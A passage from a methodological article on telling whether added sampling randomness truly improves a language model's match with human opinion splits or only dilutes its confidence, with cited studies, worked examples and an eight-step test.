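The spread grew about fifteenfold while the correlation stayed near 0.88. Averaging five scores reduces a standard deviation of 1.01 to about 0.45, much less than the differences between the levels. In the larger set of responses, the average scores at the three levels were −9.2, 6.0 and 9.5. A test with groups this far apart would miss a loss of accuracy on responses of similar quality.

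The correlation was also with the level of sycophancy the researchers had asked for, not with human ratings. The check shows that the added randomness did not ruin the judge's ranking, but it gives no sign that randomness improved it, since the judge did just as well at a temperature of 0.

### Repeated runs of reasoning models

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) tested whether models and people find the same questions hard. Abductive reasoning means choosing the best explanation when the evidence doesn't settle which one is right. Each of the 160 questions gave the beginning and end of a short story and two accounts of what might have happened in between. Arthur collected answers from 120 people, on 40 questions each, and calculated the correlation between whether a model got a question right and the share of people who did.

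The models were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. At a temperature of 0, Arthur ran each model once. At higher temperatures, each model's answer was the majority vote over 25 runs, or 10 for DeepSeek-R1. The middle column uses the temperature each model's developers recommend, which is 1 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.6 for the other two.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Recommended temperature | Temperature 2 |
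|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

GPT-OSS-20B matched the human pattern better with sampling, while DeepSeek-R1 matched it slightly worse at each step. With 160 questions, a correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.06, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Arthur reports no significance test for them.

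The sampled results also differ from the greedy ones in both temperature and number of runs. A single run at a temperature of 1 would show how much of GPT-OSS-20B's gain came from voting. Voting also discards information, since a question the model gets right in 13 of 25 runs counts the same as one it gets right every time. The share of correct runs would give a graded measure to compare with the share of people who answered correctly.

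Arthur did use averages for the study's main question, whether models write longer chains of thought on questions that take people longer. With averaging, the correlation between chain length and human response time, controlling for question length, rose from 0.41 to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-20B and from 0.23 to 0.32 for Qwen3-32B. DeepSeek-R1's rise, from about 0.33 to 0.37, was not statistically significant.

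Arthur's explanation is that the length of any one chain of thought is partly accidental, which weakens its correlation with anything else. If the real differences between questions have variance *V* and the accidental variation in one run has variance *N*, averaging *n* runs gives

measured correlation = true correlation × √(*V* / (*V* + *N*/*n*))

If *V* and *N* are equal, a single run gives 71% of the true correlation and an average of 25 runs gives 98%. A temperature of 2 made GPT-OSS-20B's chains of thought so variable in length that the correlation fell to 0.22 and had not settled after 25 runs. Arthur estimates that a stable average would take more than 268 runs.

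These gains come from measuring the model's behaviour more precisely. Diluted confidence does not explain them, because making all of a model's chains of thought more similar in length by a common factor would not change the correlation on the logarithmic scale Arthur used.

### What majority voting removes

A majority vote returns the most common of several sampled answers. Researchers call this self-consistency when each answer comes at the end of a separate chain of thought. Majority voting works well when a question has one right answer and the model usually finds it, because the right answers then outnumber the occasional mistakes.

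When people disagree on a question, the same process removes the minority's answer. Suppose a model has learned the human split in the running case exactly, so it answers A 70% of the time. The table shows what happens when the software samples several answers and returns the majority answer.

| Answers per vote | Returns A | Agrees with a random person | Distance from the human split |
|---|---|---|---|
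| 1 | 70% | 58% | 0 |
| 3 | 78% | 61% | 0.08 |
| 11 | 92% | 67% | 0.22 |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 70% | 0.30 |

Voting over 11 answers has the same effect here as lowering the temperature to about 0.34. To show how the answers split, one can keep all 11 and report the proportions.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how many votes a judge needs to reach a stable verdict. Two small OpenAI models compared pairs of responses to 29 tasks, 50 times each, at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. The rate was about 5% or less on half of the tasks, but on a few the verdicts were close to a coin toss. An 11-vote majority matched the 50-vote majority 95% of the time on average, and the most variable tasks needed 15 votes.

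Yagubyan chose responses of similar quality, so judges may be more consistent on ordinary comparisons. The order of the two responses also varied at random between trials, so some of the apparent randomness may come from the judges' sensitivity to order. The target was the judge's own long-run verdict, and the study had no human preferences to compare it with.

When a verdict is almost evenly divided, reporting a near tie would take fewer votes and be more informative than voting until the favourite is clear. If a judge prefers one response 52% of the time, we calculate that identifying the favourite with 95% reliability would take about 1,700 votes.

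### Errors that all samples share

In the running case, sampling ten thousand answers would show very precisely that the model gives A 98% of the time, but not that 70% of people choose A. The first term of the squared-error formula comes from this gap between the model and people, and it doesn't depend on the number of samples.

Majority voting can make a model less accurate when it favours the wrong answer. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a study of combining human and machine decisions, majority voting on questions with two options works only if each voter is right more often than chance and the voters' errors are not highly correlated. A model that is right 40% of the time fails the first condition, and taking the majority of 11 of its answers lowers the success rate to about 25%.

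Combining answers from different models can correct errors, but only if the models make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares panels of repeated samples from one model with panels of several models that are equally accurate on their own. Repeated samples tend to contain the same errors, which limits the vote's accuracy. Their level of agreement can still be a good guide to how likely the answer is to be right, so a one-model panel may be better calibrated than a mixed panel but less accurate.

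Models from different developers often share mistakes too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting gave no way to identify which one. The comparison slightly favors the single model, because nobody can be sure which model is best before seeing the results.

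For the same reason, a judge that gives the same verdict every time may still disagree with people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes an earlier study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable results that correlated only weakly with a human panel's ratings.

Combining samples can remove some shared errors if the samples vary whatever causes them, such as the order of the responses. One of Yagubyan's judges, GPT-4o-mini, favoured the first response on 21 of the 29 tasks, and asking again in the same order would only repeat that preference. Wang and colleagues asked each question in both orders. They had Llama 3.1 8B choose between two responses or declare a tie. Its accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% when they took the most likely verdict in each order and then combined the two, and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities from both orders before taking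 the most likely verdict. The judge often changed its verdict when the order changed, but it tended to be more confident in the order that favoured the better response, and averaging the probabilities preserved that difference in confidence.

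## How to test whether a gain in agreement is real

A method that improves a model's match with people adds doubt mainly to questions on which people disagree, while one that only dilutes the model's confidence adds doubt to every question. Both can improve the average score, so telling them apart takes several checks, set out in order in the eight steps below. The first six steps need only the model's answers and how people's answers split on each question. The last two also need individual people's answers and repeated runs.

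This invented example has four questions, each with two answers, A and B, because a single question can't show where a method adds doubt. People are divided on questions 2 and 3, and nearly all agree on questions 1 and 4. One method averages the model's answer probabilities with an even split, giving the even split 30% of the weight. The other, the selective method, lowers the model's confidence mostly on questions 2 and 3.

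| Question | People who choose A | Original model | 30% mixing | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 84.3% | 97% |
| 2 | 60% | 95% | 81.5% | 70% |
| 3 | 40% | 90% | 78% | 55% |
| 4 | 5% | 2% | 16.4% | 4% |
| Mean squared error | | 0.094 | 0.054 | 0.008 |

Mixing cuts the error by 43%, although it makes the match worse on both of the clear questions.

### Step 1: Fix the target and choose the noise level on other questions

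The developer should decide in advance whether the method is supposed to match the majority, a randomly drawn person or the whole split. Otherwise the developer could easily try several measures and report only the one that improved. In the example, the target is the whole split and the measure is mean squared error.

The noise level also needs to be chosen on questions that aren't used for the test. Suppose 30% mixing worked best on a separate set of questions, but 47% would have given a lower error, 0.048, on the four test questions. A developer who tuned the method on the test questions would report the 0.048 but couldn't expect to get it again on new questions. If the gain disappears on questions that weren't used to choose the settings, the method fails at this step.

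Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) ran this check in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They collected 1,618 dilemmas, each with about 32 human judgements, from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They measured the gap between the share of people who judged the behaviour acceptable and the share of a model's answers with that verdict.

To make the answers more varied, the researchers identified which of 60 moral values, such as honesty or autonomy, people mention when they discuss each topic. For every simulated answer, a program added a random profile of these values to the prompt. The average gap was 8 percentage points, compared with 22 for the best alternative, which pooled answers from several models. On 300 dilemmas that had not been used to build the list of values, the gap fell from 24 points to 11. The reduction was 54% on these new dilemmas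 and 64% on the original ones, so most of the gain remained.

One of the method's settings controls how far the values for a topic can differ from the overall average. Russo and colleagues tried five levels. The one they used gave a gap of 8.0 points, and the levels on either side gave 13.7 and 11.6. Because the results are so sensitive to this setting, the figure from new dilemmas is the one to trust. But those dilemmas come from the same forum, so testing on them can't show whether the method works on questions from other sources.

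### Step 2: Score three simple rivals

An even split is the first baseline to compare against because it requires no knowledge. Its error in the example is 0.106, and the original model and both methods have lower errors.

The second rival predicts the average human split for every question, with the average taken from separate questions. It tests whether the method captures anything about individual questions. In the example, people choose A 50% of the time on average, so this rival is the same as the even split, as is common when the choice of which answer to call A is arbitrary. A version that is harder to beat keeps the model's preferred answer and gives it the same probability on every question, equal to the average share of people who choose it. Here that share is 72.5% and the error is 0.056. Mixing is hardly better, with an error of 0.054.

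The third rival is the original model, diluted until its answers are as uncertain on average as the method's. If the original gives A probability *q*ᵢ on question *i* and the method gives it *r*ᵢ, the amount of mixing λ has to satisfy

(1/*n*) Σᵢ *H*((1 − λ)*q*ᵢ + λ/2) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *H*(*r*ᵢ)

where *H* is the entropy of a two-way choice and *n* is the number of questions. The selective method has a mean entropy of 0.58 bits. Mixing 21% of an even split into the original model gives the same entropy, with an error of 0.062. A temperature of 1.84 also gives it, with an error of 0.048. The selective method's error of 0.008 is far below both, so its advantage can't come from the amount of doubt alone.

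The 30% mixing method has a mean entropy of 0.68 bits, which is higher than the selective method's, and the diluted version used for comparison is the same method. A temperature of 2.25 gives the same entropy with a lower error, 0.039. Temperature does better because it lowers confidence less on the answers where the model's confidence is highest, and in this example that confidence is mostly justified.

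The best diluted version is worth reporting as well as the matched one. In the example, mixing can't bring the error below 0.048, and changing the temperature can't bring it below about 0.034. A method that beats its matched version but not the best temperature has no practical advantage. For dropout, the entropy must be computed from probabilities averaged over many masks, for the reason given earlier.

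The dilemmas of Russo and colleagues show why every table of results should include the even split. They sorted the dilemmas into five groups of almost equal size by the share of people on the majority side, from 50–60% up to 90–100%. By our arithmetic, an even split would be about 0.25 away from people on average. At a temperature of 0, all ten models they tested were further away, at 0.29 to 0.41. Raising the temperature to 1 brought every model closer, to between 0.23 and 0.34, but only o1 and o3-mini ended up closer than the even split. Without that comparison, the ten improvements would have looked like strong evidence for randomness.

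The method with random value profiles passes this test easily, at 0.08. Russo and colleagues also tried randomly drawn profiles built from six broad moral categories, such as fairness and loyalty. These brought no improvement, which is evidence against the idea that any random change to the prompt would help. But they don't report whether the two kinds of profile made the answers equally varied, so a matched comparison is still needed.

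Hu and colleagues statistically separated the effect of entropy from other effects. They estimated that instruction tuning lowered models' scores by 1.74 points on their 100-point scale by making the answers less varied, and raised them by 6.46 points in other ways. The same analysis could estimate how much of a method's gain comes from entropy, but less directly than a comparison with a diluted rival, because it depends on assumptions about what else affects the score.

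A model can beat these baselines on average and still fail on particular subjects. On questions about conspiracy theories and humour, even the best models in that study often did worse than an even split.

### Step 3: Report a measure that shrinkage doesn't move

At least one measure should ignore the strength of the model's preferences, such as the cosine between the model's leans and people's, measured from 50%. In the example, the cosine is 0.74 for the original model, 0.74 after mixing, and 0.96 for the selective method. If the distance falls but the cosine doesn't change, the method has probably only reduced the model's confidence.

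Temperature can change the cosine a little. In the example, a temperature of 1.84 raises it to 0.80, so the selective method should be compared with 0.80 as well as 0.74.

Rank correlation would have been a poor choice here. The original model already ranks the four questions by the probability of A in the same order as people do, so its rank correlation is 1 and can't improve. A lack of improvement on this measure therefore wouldn't show that adding randomness had failed.

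A better cosine doesn't guarantee that a model will match the majority's answer more often. On question 3, 60% of people choose B, but the selective method still gives A 55%. The method matches the majority on three of the four questions, the same as the original model.

### Step 4: Check that doubt rises where people disagree

This step compares the model's entropy with people's, question by question. The table gives the averages in bits for the example.

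| | Clear questions | Divisive questions | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Original model | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 30% mixing | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Selective method | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.58 |

The last column doesn't distinguish the two methods, because both are 0.05 bits from people's average. But mixing added more entropy to the clear questions than to the divisive ones, which counts against it. The selective method added about five times as much to the divisive questions.

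Scherrer and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2023, using 28 models. They used 687 scenarios in which one action was clearly better, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 in which neither was, such as whether to help a dying parent end her life. Most models strongly favoured the better action in the clear scenarios and were unsure in the ambiguous ones. Several of the larger models, including GPT-4, clearly preferred one action in most of the ambiguous scenarios too, with an average split of about 80/20.

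The result shows that models can be more uncertain on ambiguous scenarios than on clear ones without any added noise. It doesn't show that their uncertainty matched people's, because the researchers had no data on how human answers split on the ambiguous scenarios. The two sets also differed in more than ambiguity. The clear scenarios paired a good action with a bad one, while the ambiguous ones paired two actions open to objection.

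When a model gave no valid answer to one form of a question, Scherrer and colleagues recorded its probability as 50%, which makes a failure to answer look like doubt. They also sampled each form of a question five times in the clear scenarios and ten times in the ambiguous ones. Measured entropy tends to be too low in small samples. A fair coin has a true entropy of 1 bit, but by our arithmetic its measured entropy averages 0.83 bits over five tosses and 0.92 bits over ten. The unequal samples can therefore create a small difference in doubt between clear and ambiguous scenarios where none exists.

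*Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Moore, Roberts and Watson, 2025) compared how people's answers split on 2,998 American survey questions with the probabilities of ten open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Nine entropy-based measures of a model's uncertainty correlated with human disagreement at 0.5 or higher in every model.

The same models were poor at predicting what people preferred. Their top answer matched people's on 27% to 43% of questions, compared with about 26.5% for guessing. The average distance between the models' full order of preference and people's ranged from 0.44 to 0.51, where identical orders score 0 and random ones average about 0.5. A model can apparently predict that a question is divisive without predicting which answer is most popular, so a model that passes this step still needs a good score on direction.

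The number of options may explain part of that correlation. It varied between questions, with an average of 3.77. A model that always gave an even split would have an entropy of 1 bit on two-option questions and 2 bits on four-option ones. People's answers also tend to spread out more when there are more options, so even this model's entropy would correlate with theirs. Moore and colleagues describe no correction for this. Researchers can correct for it by comparing questions with the same number of options, or by dividing each entropy by the maximum for that number of options.

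Matching people's average entropy isn't enough either. In *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, Falk and Lapesa (2025) trained several models to label the moral themes in texts. On 16,000 Reddit posts, one model's average entropy differed from the annotators' by only 0.002. But the rank correlation between its entropy and theirs was just 0.20, so the posts with the most uncertain model labels were often not the ones annotators disagreed on most.

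### Step 5: Check that answers stay right where people agree

A method can pass the previous step and still add too much doubt to easy questions, so the developer should report the error separately for questions with high and low human agreement. On the two clear questions in the example, the mean squared error is 0.0013 for the original model, 0.0122 after mixing and 0.0003 for the selective method. Mixing makes the error on these questions almost ten times as large, but the overall average still improves because the gain on the divisive questions is larger.

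Falk and Lapesa found this failure in a real model. They trained RoBERTa on soft labels and compared it with a group of five RoBERTa models trained on majority labels. On the Reddit posts, soft labels reduced the average total variation distance from 0.113 to 0.103 and raised the entropy correlation from 0.29 to 0.41. The higher correlation suggests that some of the model's uncertainty was on posts where the annotators disagreed. But the soft-label model was also too unsure on posts where they agreed. It was underconfident on average, whereas the group had been overconfident.

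The smallest models in the study by Scherrer and colleagues were unsure overall in clear scenarios, for two different reasons. Small OpenAI models strongly favoured one answer each time, but that answer changed with the wording or the order of the options. Small Google and BigScience models gave the options close to even probabilities whatever the wording. Rewording the questions and swapping the options would distinguish these cases in any test of added noise.

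In a few of the clear scenarios, at least seven of the 28 models strongly preferred the worse action. These scenarios were often about sport or games, such as faking a foul in basketball. Noise would improve the score on such questions by making a model less confident in its wrong answer, without fixing the mistake. It therefore helps to separate the clear questions that the original model got right from those it got wrong.

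Russo and colleagues reported their results by how much people agreed. The pooled answers of several models were close to people's when more than 90% of people agreed, but about 0.30 away on the most divisive dilemmas, where the GPT models were about 0.34 away. Overconfidence would produce this pattern. A model that always gave the majority answer would be about 0.05 away in the group with the most agreement and 0.45 away in the group with the least. A model that always split its answers evenly would show the opposite pattern.

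With random value profiles, the gap on the most divisive dilemmas fell from 31 points to 5. This drop alone is weak evidence of a real gain, because an even split would also be about 5 points off there. But an even split would be 45 points off on the dilemmas where people agree most, and 25 points off on average across all five groups. The method was 8 points off on average, so it can't have worked by making every answer even.

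This step is impossible with a dataset that contains only divisive questions. Nie and colleagues chose most of their sentence pairs from cases where only three of five earlier annotators had agreed. Researchers still use the collection to compare models with people, for example in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026). The part of the collection that asks which of two events better explains a short story is more suitable. Nie and colleagues used a whole existing test set for it, so it contains many questions on which people agree and many on which they are divided.

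### Step 6: Shuffle the human splits between questions

Shuffling gives each question the human split from another question, chosen at random. The set of splits stays the same, but the model's knowledge of particular questions no longer helps. Any gain that remains must come from the general spread of the model's answers.

Running this test by comparing the method with the original model can mislead. The table shows the errors in the example, with the last column averaged over all 24 arrangements of the four splits.

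| | Real splits | Shuffled splits |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.094 | 0.315 |
| 30% mixing | 0.054 | 0.208 |
| Original, diluted to the selective method's entropy | 0.062 | 0.237 |
| Selective method | 0.008 | 0.225 |

Mixing's gain over the original remains after the splits are shuffled, as expected for diluted confidence, and rises from 0.040 to 0.106. But the selective method's gain also remains, at 0.086 before shuffling and 0.090 after, because any model does better on random splits when it is less confident, and the selective method is less confident than the original.

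The better comparison is with the diluted rival from step 2, which has the same average doubt. The selective method beats it by 0.054 with the real splits but by only 0.012 with the shuffled ones, so more than three quarters of its advantage depends on matching the right doubt to the right question. If shuffling doesn't reduce a method's advantage over the diluted rival, there is no evidence that the method matches doubt to individual questions.

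Shuffling many times also shows how often chance alone would produce an advantage this large. In the example, 6 of the 24 arrangements, counting the real one, give the selective method at least the advantage it actually had. Four questions are therefore far too few for a firm conclusion. With hundreds of questions, the developer can draw a thousand or more random arrangements and count how many give an advantage at least as large as the real one.

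Moore and colleagues ran a related test on the general knowledge benchmark MMLU. They split the questions by whether a model was certain or uncertain, and compared how closely its answers followed the distribution of correct answers in each group. They then assigned the questions to the two groups at random 1,000 times. The difference between the real groups was almost always unusual compared with the differences between the random groups. For one version of Mistral 7B, however, most of the measures showed an unusual difference in the wrong direction. A shuffle test can show that a link is not due to chance, but the developer still has to check that it runs in the desired direction.

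Shuffling should stay within questions that have the same number of options, because splits over different numbers of options can't be compared. Even then, it removes information about both which answer people prefer and how much they disagree. Shuffling only among questions that also have the same majority answer would keep the information about which answer people prefer and test the information about how much they disagree.

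### Step 7: Estimate how well half of the people predict the other half

The split of human answers to each question comes from a sample of people, so even a perfect model can't match it exactly. To measure this limit, the researcher randomly divides the people who answered each question into two halves, then scores one half's answers against the other's as if they came from a model.

If a share *p* of the population chooses A and *n* people answered, the expected squared difference between the halves is

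4*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*

Both halves contain sampling error but a perfect model has none, so its expected error against the full sample, *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, is a quarter of the expected difference between the halves. With 100 people per question in the example, the halves would differ by 0.006 on average and a perfect model would score 0.001. With ten people per question, the figures would be 0.058 and 0.014. The selective method would then score about 0.023 instead of 0.008, and it would be hard to tell how much of that error came from the method and how much from sampling.

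The measures from steps 3 and 4 also have limits. If the questions that divide one half of the people differ from those that divide the other half, no model can achieve a high entropy correlation, and a low one is weak evidence about the method.

Nie and colleagues show that small samples can be unreliable on contested questions. They collected 100 new judgements for each of a group of sentence pairs that had originally been labelled by five people. The majority answer changed for 25% of the pairs in one set and 32% in another. For one pair, three of the original five annotators had said that the second sentence followed from the first, but 93 of the 100 new annotators said that it neither followed from the first nor contradicted it. A method tested on the old labels could have been marked wrong for giving the answer that most of the new annotators chose.

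The limit also helps to spot scores that are too good. Russo and colleagues sampled the model as many times per dilemma as there were human judgements, about 32 on average. Even if the model's probabilities perfectly matched the observed human split on an evenly divided dilemma, 32 independent answers would differ from that split by about 7 points on average, by our arithmetic. The reported gap on the most divisive dilemmas is only 5 points. The researchers may have averaged several runs before calculating it, and a reader would need to know whether they did to compare the figure with others.

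Even newer models remain well short of this limit on the sentence pairs. But *Lost in Inference* found that the larger ones came closer to it, which was not true of the older models.

Comparing two halves of the sample can't detect careless answers, because careless people end up in both halves and make the questions look more divisive than they are. Nie and colleagues dealt with this by mixing in control pairs on which almost everyone agrees. About 40% of the people who applied to label sentence pairs failed the entry test, and the researchers later blocked 14% for poor accuracy. The comparison also can't show whether the sample represents anyone else. Two halves of a Reddit forum, for example, may agree closely with each other but differ from the wider public.

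### Step 8: Repeat the random runs and give intervals

A random method's score varies from run to run, so one run can't show that a small gain is real. The developer should repeat both the method and the diluted baseline, using the same number of answers per question for each.

Too few answers can also hide a real gain. The sampling error described earlier, *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* for *n* answers, is larger for uncertain models. With ten answers per question, the selective method's measured error would rise from 0.008 to about 0.021, while the original model's would rise only from 0.094 to 0.098.

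Repeated runs measure only the variation that comes from the method's own randomness. Russo and colleagues repeated their experiment ten times and reported a gap of 8.0 ± 0.2 points, but on new dilemmas the gap was 11 points. An interval should therefore also reflect the choice of questions. A simple way is to calculate the method's advantage over its rival on each question, then get the standard error of the average by dividing the standard deviation of these advantages by the square root of the number of questions. In the example, the average advantage is 0.054 and its standard error is 0.035, so chance could explain it. With 400 questions and the same standard deviation, the standard error would be 0.0035.

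The wording of the prompt can matter more than either. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum and asked who was at fault. They first ran every dilemma three times without changing anything. A model's three answers differed on 3.9% of dilemmas for GPT-4.1, the lowest rate of the four, and on 13.4% for DeepSeek V3, the highest.

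A gain measured with one prompt may not hold with another, and intervals from repeated runs of the same prompt don't measure that variation. Small changes to the story, such as a different place or time of day, changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the range of the models' own inconsistency. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%, although this added no information about the dilemma.

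Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested whether a model's uncertainty predicts which verdicts will change. They measured uncertainty on runs 2 to 15 and counted changes against run 1, because using the same runs for both could create a correlation by chance. The correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.49. A developer who uses repeated runs to find the questions where a model is unsure, and then measures the gain on those questions, also needs separate runs for the two steps.

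### From results to a verdict

The mixing method in the example fits the second row of the table. The selective method fits the fifth row, but four questions are too few to confirm this.

| Pattern of results | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The method does no better than an even split or the average human split | No evidence that it knows anything about individual questions |
| It beats those two but not the diluted original, and the cosine hardly changes | Diluted confidence, which a higher temperature could provide more cheaply |
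| Doubt rises where people disagree, but the preferred answers are often wrong | It can detect disagreement but not predict opinion |
| It beats the diluted original but gets worse where people agree | Some real gain, with too much noise on clear questions |
| It beats the diluted original, clear answers hold, and shuffling removes most of the advantage | A real gain in matching people on individual questions |
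| The advantage is within the range of chance, or disappears with another prompt | No verdict without more questions, people, runs or prompts |
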